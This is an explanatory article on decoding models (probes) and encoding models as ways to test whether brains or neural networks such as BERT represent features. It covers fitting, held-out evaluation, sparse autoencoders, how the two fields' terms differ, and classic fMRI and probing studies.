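# Decoding models (probes) and encoding models: two ways to test whether a system represents a feature

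## Predicting features from activity, and activity from features

Decoding models and encoding models are statistical tools for finding out what information a brain or an artificial neural network holds in its internal activity. Both relate measurements of that activity to a numerical description of what the system was processing at the time. A decoding model predicts the description from the activity, and an encoding model does the reverse. Both come from neuroscience. AI researchers call decoding models probes and use them widely, but encoding models of artificial networks were rare until recently.

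Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model, a neural network that predicts missing or upcoming words, represents a word's grammatical category, such as noun, verb or adjective. The network processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every word, one number per unit. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, has twelve layers of 768 units. The researcher runs thousands of sentences through BERT, picks a layer, and records each word's 768 numbers along with the category a linguist would give the word.

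To answer by decoding, the researcher looks for a rule that turns the 768 numbers into a category, then tests it on words not used to find it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes this as the typical design of a probing study. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) ran such a test on 25 language models and six languages for a related property, inflection (for example, whether a noun is plural or a verb is in the past tense). In English, their simplest probes were right about 90 to 100 per cent of the time at every layer.

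With an encoding model, the researcher tries to predict the 768 numbers from the category. If a unit tends to be more active for verbs than for nouns, knowing the category improves the prediction for that unit, so category accounts for some of the variation in the layer. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) used encoding models to test whether BERT represents grammar, with a fuller set of grammatical features that included each word's category and its place in the sentence's structure.

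The two procedures use the same data but test different things. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) explain in *Probing artificial neural networks* that a decoding model shows whether the feature can be predicted from the activity, even if the activity also varies with other things. An encoding model shows how much of the variation in the activity the feature explains.

### Terms and notation

*Activity* means the measured responses of a system. In a brain, these may be the firing rates of neurons or the signals that functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records from voxels, which are small volumes of tissue. In an artificial network, they are the activations of its units. A *feature* is a property of the input or the task, defined independently of the system, that researchers suspect the system represents. Examples are grammatical category and the orientation of an edge in a picture.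 In *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024) wrote sentences that differ in chosen features, such as "He smiles" and "He smiled", which differ in tense. The same stimulus can usually be described in several ways. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, a tutorial on fMRI methods, gives the example of a video, which could be described by how much motion there is in each part of the screen or by the kinds of object in view. Each description serves as a hypothesis about what some part of the brain represents.

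Let A be a table of activity with one row for each stimulus and one column for each unit. Let F be a table of features with the same rows and one column for each feature. A category enters F as several columns, one for each possible category, with a 1 in the column that applies to the word and a 0 in the others. The two models are then

F ≈ AW (decoding)

A ≈ FB (encoding)

where W and B are tables of weights. W has a row for each unit and a column for each feature; B has a row for each feature and a column for each unit. The sign ≈ is there because the predictions are hardly ever exact.

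Both models are linear maps, so each predicted number is a weighted sum of the model's inputs. For example, a probe for nouns in a layer of two units might have weights 0.8 and −0.5. A word that gives the units activity of 1.0 and 0.2 gets a score of 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. A word that gives them 0.1 and 0.9 gets 0.08 − 0.45 = −0.37. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe labels only the first word a noun. In an encoding model with category as the only feature, the best prediction for a unit is its average activity over the words of that category. If a unit averages 0.9 on nouns and 0.2 on verbs, its column of B consists of those two numbers. Each unit has its own column, so researchers usually fit encoding models one unit or one voxel at a time.

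Only the relation between features and activity is assumed to be linear. The features themselves can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the raw stimulus. Whether a photograph shows a teapot, for example, can't be computed as a weighted sum of its pixels. Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011) argue in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* that because most of the interesting computations in a brain are nonlinear, the nonlinear part belongs in the definition of the features. The features that a region represents should then have the simplest possible relation to its activity.

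### Fitting a model and testing it

Fitting a model means choosing its weights. The usual criterion is least squares: out of all possible weights, take those that make the sum of the squared errors smallest. Many researchers add a penalty on large weights, which steadies the result when there are many units or features, and this variant goes by the name of ridge regression. Li and Subramani fitted their linear probes in this way. In the notation above, the weights are

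W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀF

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and λ is a number that sets the strength of the penalty. Exchanging A and F in the formula gives the weights B of the encoding model, and Shen and colleagues also used ridge regression to fit theirs.

A close fit to the data used to set a model's weights is very weak evidence that the system represents the feature. A probe on a layer of 768 units has 768 weights for each category, and given only 500 words it can usually reproduce any labels, even random ones. This problem, called overfitting, can produce high accuracy even when the activity contains no information about the feature. Researchers therefore test a model on *held-out data*, which they don't use for fitting. Shen and colleagues had about 180,000 pairs of features and activity for their text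 model, and they fitted it on 80 per cent of them and tested it on the other 20 per cent. When data are scarcer, researchers can repeat the split so that different portions serve as test data in turn. The decoding analyses in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* used five such splits of the experimental trials, each with 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing. They also split each training portion again to choose the strength of the penalty, so that the test trials didn't influence that choice.

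A successful test supports a broader conclusion when the held-out data differ more from the training data. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) gives the example of a decoder that tells a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog. If the test uses new measurements of responses to the same two pictures, success shows only that the pictures evoke different activity, which would be true almost anywhere in the visual system, starting with the eye. To show that a region distinguishes cats from dogs, the researcher has to test the decoder on pictures of other cats and dogs. Similarly, testing a grammar probe on new occurrences of words from its training data supports a narrower conclusion than testing it on words that were not in that data. An encoding model that predicts responses to new photographs supports a claim about photographs of that kind, but not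 yet about drawings.

The score depends on what the model predicts. For categories it is normally *accuracy*, the share of correct answers, which is meaningful only when compared with a baseline. If 40 per cent of the words in a text are nouns, a rule that always answers "noun" is right 40 per cent of the time without using the activity. Shen and colleagues included this majority baseline in their plots of decoding accuracy for the same reason.

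For quantities, such as the activity of a unit or the depth of a word in a sentence's grammatical tree, the score is usually *explained variance*, written R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

The denominator measures how much the quantity varies, and the numerator measures how much of that variation remains after the model's predictions. If a unit's squared deviations add up to 100 and the model's squared errors to 70, R² is 0.3, and the *unexplained variance*, 1 − R², is 0.7. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than always guessing the mean scores 0, and a bad model can score below 0 on held-out data. *Machine learning for neuroimaging with scikit-learn*, a guide to software for brain imaging, likewise describes R² as the reduction in error that a fitted model achieves over a constant.

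A probe's accuracy can be high and an encoding model's R² low for the same layer, because a feature can be fully readable from the layer's activity while explaining little of its variance. Suppose that ten of the 768 units follow grammatical category exactly, that the other 758 vary with things unrelated to it, and that all the units vary by the same amount. A probe can use the ten units to predict the category correctly every time. An encoding model with category as its only feature explains just 10/768 of the layer's variance, an R² of about 0.013.

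### Information, format and use

People who say that a layer or a brain region "represents" a feature may mean one of three things, and the stronger claims need more evidence.

The weakest claim is that the activity carries *information* about the feature, meaning that someone who knew the activity could guess the feature better than someone who did not. A decoding or encoding model supports this claim if it reliably beats the baseline on held-out data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas treat the choice between the two models for this purpose as a technical matter that depends on which one handles measurement noise better.

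Finding information about a feature in a region's activity is weak evidence of what the region does, because the information may be in a form that later stages couldn't easily use. The activity of the retina must already contain, in some form, everything the visual system works out from a picture alone. A sufficiently powerful decoder could in principle extract it, but that wouldn't show that the retina recognises objects. A stronger claim is that the information is in a format that simple later processing could read. Neuroscientists call such information *explicit*, and the common test for it is whether a linear decoder can recover the feature. A neuron can compute something like a weighted sum of its inputs, so if a linear decoder succeeds, a single neuron that receives enough of the same signals could also recover the feature in one step. In the retina, the patterns for cats and dogs are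 so entangled that a linear decoder trained on one set of animals should fail on another. In a region where the decoder succeeds on new animals, information about the category is explicit. Linear decoding is an imperfect stand-in for what later stages can do. Ivanova and colleagues point out that many computations in the dendrites of neurons, and most of the steps between layers in language models, are nonlinear, so later stages may be able to use information that a linear decoder misses.

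The strongest claim is that the system *uses* the information. For grammatical category, this would mean that later layers rely on it, for instance to choose between "run" and "runs". Kriegeskorte and Douglas include use in their definition of representation, by which activity in a brain region represents something about the world when its function is to pass that information to downstream regions, and those regions use it to guide successful behaviour. The definition also applies to an artificial network if we treat later layers as the downstream regions and the network's output as the behaviour. A *representation* is then activity that carries information about a feature and has the function of passing it to later processing.

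The functional clause rules out many cases. A researcher may be able to decode a feature from activity that does not have the function of representing it, just as a mechanic can tell an engine's speed from its sound even though no part of the engine uses the sound. According to Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, successful decoding indicates that the information is present, but calling it represented is a further interpretation that needs evidence of how the information affects other regions and behaviour. The most direct evidence of this kind comes from *interventions*, in which researchers change the activity and observe what happens next.

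### From neurons to voxels to language models

Encoding and decoding both began with recordings from neurons. Physiologists varied a stimulus and described how a neuron's firing rate changed with it, which is the encoding question, and *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* traces the encoding models of brain imaging to that work. Decoding also spread from neuronal recordings to imaging. In 2003 David Cox and Robert Savoy showed people pictures of objects such as birds, chairs, garden gnomes and teapots in an fMRI scanner, and trained classifiers to identify the kind of object from the pattern of activity across voxels. In 2008 Kendrick Kay and colleagues built an encoding model. They described photographs by the position, orientation and fineness of the stripes in them, fitted weights from these features to each voxel in the visual areas, and predicted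 the responses to photographs they had not used in the fitting. Naselaris and colleagues compared the two experiments and found the same components in both: stimuli, features, a brain region and a fitting algorithm. The main difference between the models was the direction of the linear map.

Probes reached AI research in 2016, when several groups independently trained classifiers on the activations of artificial networks. One of those studies, by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, found that object categories become easier to separate linearly from one layer of an object-recognition network to the next. The great majority of later probes were also decoding models. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) surveyed what neuroscience has to offer the study of AI systems, and still described encoding models as comparatively absent from the study of those systems. They also warned that machine learning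 traditionally uses "encoder" and "decoder" in another sense.

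## How neuroscience and machine learning use "encoder" and "decoder"

In neuroscience, "encoding" and "decoding" describe the direction of a researcher's model relative to the system under study. The system's activity is the code, so an encoding model predicts activity from features, and a decoding model predicts features from activity. Holdgraf, Rieger and colleagues (2017), in *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology*, note that the features a decoding model predicts can describe a sensory stimulus, an experimental condition or an internal state.

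In machine learning, an encoder and a decoder are usually parts of a network. The encoder turns an input into an internal code, and the decoder turns that code into an output. A neuroscientist's decoding model, by contrast, is a separate tool that plays no part in the brain's processing.

Research on language models uses both vocabularies, so "encoder" can be ambiguous. Ivanova and colleagues use the neuroscience sense when they describe most probes as decoders and suggest training encoders as well, but many AI researchers would take "encoder" to mean a network such as BERT. Shen and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by using the names *decoding probe* and *encoding probe*.

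### Autoencoders and transformers

The simplest network with both parts is the autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write it as

z = encoder(x)

x̂ = decoder(z)

where x is the input, z is the code and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts both parts to make the squared error between x̂ and x small. Copying the input would be trivial if the code had room for all of it, so in one classic design z has far fewer numbers than x. An image of 784 pixels might have to pass through a code of 30 numbers, for example, and those 30 then have to summarise the image well enough for the decoder to rebuild it.

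The transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, originally had both parts too, because it was designed for translation. The encoder takes in the whole source sentence and produces a list of numbers for each word. The decoder produces the translation one word at a time, using the encoder's numbers and the words it has already produced. Many later designs kept only one part. In an encoder-only transformer, such as BERT, each word's numbers depend on the words on both sides of it, and a small extra layer turns those numbers into an answer, such as a missing word. A decoder-only transformer, such as OpenAI's GPT models, produces text one word at a time, and each word's numbers depend only on that word and the ones before it. The same layers process the prompt and generate the reply, without a separate encoder.

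A researcher can fit either a decoding model or an encoding model to a network with any of these names. Every layer of a decoder-only transformer, for example, has activations, which a decoding model can use to predict features and an encoding model can predict from features. Shen and colleagues' encoding model of BERT was a linear map that predicted BERT's activations, separate from BERT's own encoder, which was already trained.

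A paper can use both vocabularies to describe a single model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale*, trained a transformer on brain recordings from mice making decisions, along with measurements of behaviour such as whisker movement. In some training steps the model predicted hidden neural activity from behaviour, which they call encoding, and in others it predicted hidden behaviour from neural activity, which they call decoding. The network is an encoder-only transformer followed by linear layers that they call decoders, with separate ones for activity and behaviour, so a decoder produces the final prediction even when the model performs neural encoding.

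### How a sparse autoencoder is built

The two fields' terms have opposite meanings in the *sparse autoencoder*, a tool for finding out what features a language model's activations contain. Individual units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents many more features than it has units by using overlapping patterns of activity, each spread across many units. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network, to separate these patterns.

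They first need a large collection of activations. For *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), researchers ran a language model over text from a public collection, saved the activations at one layer, and trained on 5 to 50 million of these lists of numbers. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides the tool itself into three components: the encoder, the decoder and the loss function, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. With A again standing for the activity, the encoder and decoder are

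F = σ(AW + b) (encoder)

Â = FB + c (decoder)

F is now a table of learned features, Â is the reconstructed activity, and b and c are constants that training also sets. The function σ makes F sparse, meaning most of its values are zero. In the simplest version, σ replaces every negative number with zero. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a version that learns a threshold for each feature, leaves values above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. For one Qwen3 language model, they trained sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features per layer, aiming for an average of 80 or 160 active features at a time.

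A common loss function is

‖A − Â‖² + λ‖F‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute feature values, weighted by λ. He, Wang and colleagues penalised the number of active features instead. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the first term prevents the encoder from producing sparse features that have nothing to do with the activations, and the second prevents it from describing every activation with a large number of small values.

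Suppose a layer has two units and a sparse autoencoder has three features, whose rows in B are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the columns of W equal the rows of B, let b and c be zero, and let every feature's threshold be 1.8. For a word with activity (1.2, 1.6), the encoder's weighted sums are 1.2, 1.6 and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0. Only the third exceeds the threshold, so the feature values are 0, 0 and 2.0. The decoder multiplies the third row of B by 2.0 and gets (1.2, 1.6), the original activity. Feature values of 1.2, 1.6 and 0 would rebuild it equally well, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the first set because it uses one feature instead of two and its values add up to 2.0 instead of 2.8.

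Apart from the constants and the threshold, the encoder has the form F ≈ AW. It computes features from activity, so in the neuroscience sense it is a decoding model. The decoder has the form A ≈ FB and is an encoding model, so He, Wang and colleagues score it by the share of variance it explains. The names are reversed because neuroscientists treat the activity as the code, while designers of sparse autoencoders treat the activity as the input and the list of features as the code. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) offers clearer names for the weights. The columns of W are "detection" directions, used to tell whether a feature is present, and the rows of B are "representation" directions, the patterns of activity that the features contribute.

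### Learned features and chosen features

In a probing study, researchers choose the features and label the data before training, then score the probe's answers against those labels. A sparse autoencoder has no labels to score against, so researchers measure how well it reconstructs its input and how many features it uses to do so. The word "feature" also changes meaning. In probing, it means a property of the input, such as grammatical category. Peng and colleagues define it as a number that the network computes, and reserve "concept" for a property that people can describe in words.

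Researchers therefore have to work out afterwards what each learned feature stands for by looking at the texts in which it is most active. There are far too many features to check by hand, so they often show another language model some texts with high values and some with low values, and ask it what the high-value texts have in common. To test the answer, they can have a language model mark which texts fit the description and compare the marks with the feature's values. Peng and colleagues give "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers" as examples of what early sparse autoencoders found. Any claim that a layer carries information about a familiar property depends on this labelling, because an autoencoder can reconstruct the layer's activity well even if nobody can tell what its features mean.

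A high R² is also less informative here than in an ordinary encoding model, where the features come from the stimulus. A sparse autoencoder computes its features from the same activity it reconstructs. With enough features and no sparsity penalty, it could copy the activity and reach an R² of 1. A high R² is only interesting if a few active features are enough to reconstruct the activity for each word.

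There may not be one correct set of features to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as the weight of the sparsity penalty varies, with no setting that stands out. The paper describes this as some evidence against a single correct decomposition, but says that confirming it would take many more experiments.

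If researchers already know which property they want to find, an ordinary probe may well be the better tool. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues that covered 113 tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the activations directly. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations contains less information than the activations themselves. They acknowledge more favourable recent results on known concepts. But they think sparse autoencoders are most useful when researchers can't name the concept in advance, for example when they want to know what a language model represents while it does addition.

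### A translation table

| Name | Input | Output | Neuroscience term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations of a network | A chosen feature, such as grammatical category | Decoding model |
| Voxel encoding model | Chosen features of the stimulus | The signal from a voxel | Encoding model |
| Encoder of a sparse autoencoder | Activations of a network | Learned features | Decoding model |
| Decoder of a sparse autoencoder | Learned features | Reconstructed activations | Encoding model |
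| Language model used to predict brain activity | The language model's activations for the text a person reads or hears | Brain activity | Encoding model |

In the last row, the language model is only part of the encoding model. *Encoding models for developmental cognitive computational neuroscience* (Nakai, Constant-Varlet and Prado, 2024) describes how researchers run the stimuli through an artificial network, take the activations of its intermediate layers as features, and fit a linear map from these features to brain activity. In one study the paper cites, features from a large language model predicted brain activity during mathematics problems better than semantic or visual features did. The language model's activations are F here because the brain is the system being studied, though they would be A in a study of the language model itself.

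### "Encodes" as a description of decoding results

Researchers often write that a system "encodes" a feature when their evidence comes from decoding. He, Achterberg and colleagues, for instance, cite fMRI decoding studies as showing how the human hippocampus encodes spatial information. Shen and colleagues argue for encoding models, but when they summarise earlier probing work, even they write that speech models encode syntax. "Encodes" here usually means only that the activity carries information about the feature, but a reader could easily think the claim came from an encoding model.

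The word "encodes" can also overstate what a probe has shown. Shen and colleagues describe a hypothetical researcher who concludes that a network encodes grammatical category because a probe predicts it with 85 per cent accuracy. Many words nearly always belong to a single category, so the probe may be relying on the word's identity instead. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* lists as an advantage of decoders that they can use any activity correlated with a feature, even activity that does not explicitly encode it. This is useful for reconstructing what a person heard, but it makes it risky to say that the decoded activity encodes the feature.

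### Encoding and decoding within the brain

Neuroscientists also apply the two words to the brain's own processing. Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that, in this sense, the encoder is the processing that produces a region's activity from sensory signals, and the decoder is the processing that uses this activity to produce behaviour. The boundary depends on which region the researcher is studying. For example, some processing leads from the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, to a later area that responds to whole objects. This processing is part of the decoder in a study of the primary visual cortex and part of the encoder in a study of the later area. The division also leaves out signals that bypass the region, which are common because brain regions do not form a single chain.

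The brain's decoder uses neural activity to produce actions, whereas a researcher's decoding model usually uses it to infer the stimulus. A model that predicts from visual activity which picture a person saw therefore works in the opposite direction to the brain's signals. A model that predicts the person's own judgement of the picture follows the direction of the signals, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas think it can then serve as a simplified model of how the brain produces that judgement.

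### Forward and backward models

Encoding models are also called *forward* or *generative* models, and decoding models are also called *backward* or *discriminative* models. A forward model describes how the features give rise to the activity. *The Multivariate Temporal Response Function (mTRF) Toolbox*, a guide to software for relating brain signals to continuous stimuli, explains that a backward model tries to reverse the process that generated the data. The terms "generative" and "discriminative" come from machine learning. A generative model gives P(A | F), the probability of each pattern of activity given the features, and a discriminative model gives P(F | A). Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, equate the two pairs of terms. A linear backward model can also be converted into a forward one. *An Examination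 of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* does this to make its classifiers' weights easier to interpret.

Calling encoding models "forward" or "generative" and decoding models "backward" avoids the conflict over sparse autoencoders, whose encoder is a backward model of the activations and whose decoder is a forward model. But "forward" and "generative" have other meanings in machine learning, where a "forward pass" is any run of a network from input to output and "generative" often describes a model that produces text or images.

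"Forward" also suggests a causal direction that may not match the experiment. If a researcher plays a sound and records the brain's reaction, an encoding model goes from cause to effect. Weichwald and colleagues point out that this reverses if the researcher records activity just before a person moves their left or right hand. The encoding model then predicts the activity from the movement, which is going from effect to cause, while a decoding model goes from cause to effect. Probes of language models can also run in either direction. A probe for the grammatical category of an input word runs against the direction of the network's processing, while a probe that predicts the network's next output word runs with it.

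## How a decoding model is built and what its accuracy shows

To build a decoding model, a researcher chooses a set of stimuli, labels each one with the feature of interest, records the activity that the stimuli produce, and fits a classifier to predict the labels from the activity. The researcher then compares the classifier's accuracy on held-out data with a baseline. Researchers usually repeat the procedure for several brain regions or layers to find where the feature is easiest to decode.

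### Stimuli, labels and recordings

A decoder can only learn the distinctions its labels make. *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* (Varoquaux and Thirion, 2014) gives the example that an experiment on brain regions that distinguish faces from houses can't show how the same regions take part in recognising letters. Stimuli with different labels also need to be alike in other respects. If all the faces are brighter than the houses, the decoder can succeed by detecting brightness.

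Recording from an artificial network is easy because the researcher can save every activation exactly. Saving the activations also speeds up fitting the probe, which takes many passes through the data. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) could run about 100 images per second through one image-recognition network, but read saved activations for 6,000 images per second from disk. A common difficulty is having too many activations. The early layers of Inception v3, another image-recognition network, produce a few million numbers per image, and a probe that used them all would take up more storage than the network itself. Alain and Bengio gave each probe a random 1,000 of these numbers.

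Brain recordings are noisy and require more choices. The researcher has to decide which property of the signal to use, such as a neuron's firing rate or the strength of an electrical signal in a given frequency range. Holdgraf and colleagues point out that even choosing a brain region is a way of selecting the data that go into the model.

### Fitting a logistic classifier

Ridge regression can predict categories, but many researchers prefer logistic regression, which predicts the probability that a stimulus belongs to a category:

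p = 1 / (1 + e^−(aw + b))

Here a is the activity for one stimulus (a row of A), w is the column of weights for the category, and b is a constant. The formula turns any weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. The noun probe described earlier, with weights of 0.8 and −0.5, gave one word a score of 0.70 and another −0.37. If b is zero, the formula gives these words probabilities of 0.67 and 0.41 of being nouns.

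Fitting chooses the weights that make the *cross-entropy loss* as small as possible:

L = −Σ [f log p + (1 − f) log(1 − p)]

where f is 1 if the stimulus belongs to the category and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over all the training stimuli. If the first word is a noun and the second isn't, they add 0.40 and 0.53 to the loss. Confident mistakes cost much more. A word that isn't a noun adds 4.6 if the probe gives it a 99 per cent chance of being one.

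With more than two categories, the classifier computes a score for each, raises e to the power of each score, and divides the results by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Alain and Bengio used this version, called a softmax classifier. The loss of such a linear classifier has no local minima, so the fitting can't get stuck on weights that are better than similar ones but not the best overall. Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use probes with several layers, which lack this property.

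### Comparing accuracy with chance

A decoder may beat the baseline by chance even if the activity is unrelated to the feature. To estimate how large a margin chance could produce, researchers often use a permutation test. They shuffle the labels so that they no longer match the stimuli, fit and score the decoder again, and repeat this many times. If the accuracy with the true labels is higher than in 95 per cent of the shuffled runs, they conventionally call it significant.

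*Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* describes an experiment that used this test on fMRI data from two monkeys, which viewed striped patterns tilted at 45° or 135°. The researchers trained a separate classifier on the voxels of each visual area. In one monkey, accuracy was 66.1 per cent in V1, the primary visual cortex, and 59.9 per cent in TE, a much later area. Both were significantly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. These decoders would not reliably identify which pattern the monkey saw, but their accuracy is good evidence that activity in the two areas depends on the pattern's orientation.

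For an artificial network, the same network before training is a useful additional baseline. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits while its weights were still random. The random layers alone reduced the error on test images from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. High accuracy in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training made the feature easy to read, unless the researcher has also probed the network before training.

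### Decoding object categories from fMRI

In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001), Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues used decoding to address a dispute about the underside of the temporal lobe, which helps people recognise what they see. Some neuroscientists thought it contained a few specialised areas, such as one for faces and one for places. Haxby and colleagues proposed that every category evokes its own pattern across a wide stretch of cortex, and that weak responses are as much a part of the pattern as strong ones. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Breakthroughs in cognitive neuroscience* describes their experiment as the first demonstration of multivariate pattern analysis, the usual name for decoding from many voxels at once.

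Six people looked at pictures of faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and meaningless patterns. Each person completed twelve runs, each with one 24-second block per category. The researchers averaged the responses to each category separately for the even-numbered and odd-numbered runs. They then compared the patterns using correlation, without fitting any weights. For example, they counted chairs as correctly distinguished from shoes if the even-run pattern for chairs was more similar to the odd-run pattern for chairs than to the odd-run pattern for shoes.

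This method was right in 96 per cent of comparisons between two categories, against 50 per cent for guessing. When the correct category had to beat all seven others, it was right 83 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. When the researchers left out every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared, accuracy fell only to 94 per cent. Accuracy was still 83 per cent within the small region that responded most strongly to faces, and the patterns there distinguished every category except shoes better than chance.

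These results are strong evidence that information about an object's category is spread widely, including in places that respond weakly to that category. Haxby and colleagues also concluded that weak responses are an integral part of how the brain represents objects. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, because the brain might not use the weak responses. The researchers also noted that brain damage can impair the recognition of faces in particular, which is hard to reconcile with such widespread information.

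### Accuracy and mutual information

In information theory, *mutual information* measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For activity and a feature it is

I(A; F) = H(F) − H(F | A)

where H(F) is the uncertainty about the feature to begin with and H(F | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the activity is known. The unit is the bit. A feature with two equally likely values, such as the tilt of the striped patterns, has an uncertainty of one bit.

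Mutual information is zero only if the activity and the feature are statistically independent. In that case, no rule for predicting the feature from the activity could do better on new data, on average, than the best guess made without the activity. A decoder that reliably does better therefore shows that the mutual information is greater than zero. Its accuracy also sets a minimum. If a feature has two equally likely values and a decoder is right with probability q, then

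I(A; F) ≥ 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

An accuracy of 66.1 per cent, as in the monkey's V1, implies at least 0.08 bits of information, and 90 per cent implies at least 0.53 bits. The true figure may be much higher, because a different decoder might make better use of the same activity.

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, object to describing such results as measurements of information in the brain. They argue that a signal is information only for a receiver that can make use of it. A decoding study shows that the signal informs the experimenter, and whether it informs the rest of the brain is a separate question. The same caution applies to artificial networks. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, probing studies flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue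 of the information present in networks' activations, but researchers still have to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence.

### When decoding fails

A decoder's failure is much weaker evidence than its success, because the activity may contain information that this decoder can't use. Suppose two units each take the values 1 and −1, with all four combinations equally common, and a word is a noun exactly when the two values are the same. Each value is then equally common among nouns and other words, so a logistic classifier achieves its lowest loss by setting both weights to zero and giving every word a probability of 0.5. A decoder that multiplied the two values would be right every time.

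In brain imaging, the measurements may also miss the information. Kravitz, Peng and Baker studied an area that responds strongly to pictures of places. They could decode the spatial layout of scenes from this area but not their semantic content, and took this as evidence that the area represents layout and not content. De-Wit and colleagues reply that a very small number of neurons might respond to the content, and fMRI could easily miss them.

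fMRI can even miss a feature that a large share of the neurons respond to. A voxel measuring 3 by 3 millimetres in V1 contains roughly 40,000 neurons, which prefer many different orientations, so one might expect their responses to average out. Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, nevertheless decoded the orientation of edges from fMRI. As de-Wit and colleagues explain, some voxels happened to respond slightly more to one orientation than to others, and the classifier combined many of these small biases. Without them, decoding would have failed, even though the neurons were just as informative.

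Sometimes decoding fails because there are too few data. In the monkey mentioned above, accuracy in area V3 was 57.5 per cent, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Decoding succeeded in V2 and V4, the areas on either side of V3 in the usual ordering of the visual system, so it would be rash to conclude that V3 carries no information about orientation.

A decoding failure is more informative in an artificial network, where the researcher can record every unit without noise. Alain and Bengio deliberately built a 128-layer network that was too deep to train normally, then added a connection that let signals bypass the first half. The network then learned its task, but the probes showed that the first half contributed nothing useful. Even here, the result concerns only what a linear classifier could read from those layers.

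### Decoding when units share noise

Decoding is a sensitive test for information when the noise in different units or voxels is correlated. This is common in fMRI, where neighbouring voxels share much of their noise. Suppose the activity of voxel 1 is 1 for pictures of cats and −1 for dogs, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2. Voxel 2 doesn't respond to the pictures but has exactly the same noise. A decoder that uses only voxel 1 is right about 69 per cent of the time, and one that uses only voxel 2 is right half the time. A decoder that subtracts voxel 2 from voxel 1 removes the noise and is always right.

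An encoding model fitted to one voxel at a time can't use the noise that voxels share. It would explain 20 per cent of the variance in voxel 1 and none in voxel 2. The gain from decoding is smaller in practice because real noise is only partly shared. A map of the decoder's weights would be misleading, because the decoder gives voxel 2 a large weight even though voxel 2 has no information about the pictures by itself.

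Other statistical methods can also account for correlated noise. Kriegeskorte and Douglas mention multivariate analysis of variance, which tests whether two sets of patterns differ. This method assumes normally distributed noise and can produce too many false positives when the noise isn't normal. A decoder may rely on the same assumption when its weights are chosen, but if the assumption is wrong, the decoder predicts held-out data less accurately, so the likely error is to miss information that is there.

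Varoquaux and Thirion argue that decoding performs a different test from single-voxel analysis, and they disagree with the common view that decoding is more sensitive because it has greater statistical power. A decoder tests a whole region at once, whereas a single-voxel analysis performs thousands of tests and has to apply a stricter standard to each. Both explanations, greater power and a different test, can be true of the same experiment. Because a decoder tests the region as a whole, its success doesn't identify which voxels carry the information.

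### Linear readout from layer to layer

If accuracy measured only the amount of information, probes should do worse in later layers of a network. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so it can lose information about the input but can't add any. The formal version of this is the *data processing inequality*, which for two successive layers A₁ and A₂ is

I(A₂; F) ≤ I(A₁; F)

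Alain and Bengio found the opposite pattern when they probed ResNet-50, a network already trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. At each of 16 points along the network's depth, they trained a softmax classifier to predict the category. The classifier at the first point was wrong on 94 per cent of the held-out photographs. The error fell to 76 per cent by the seventh point, 51 per cent by the thirteenth and 31 per cent by the last, rising only once along the way, by one percentage point.

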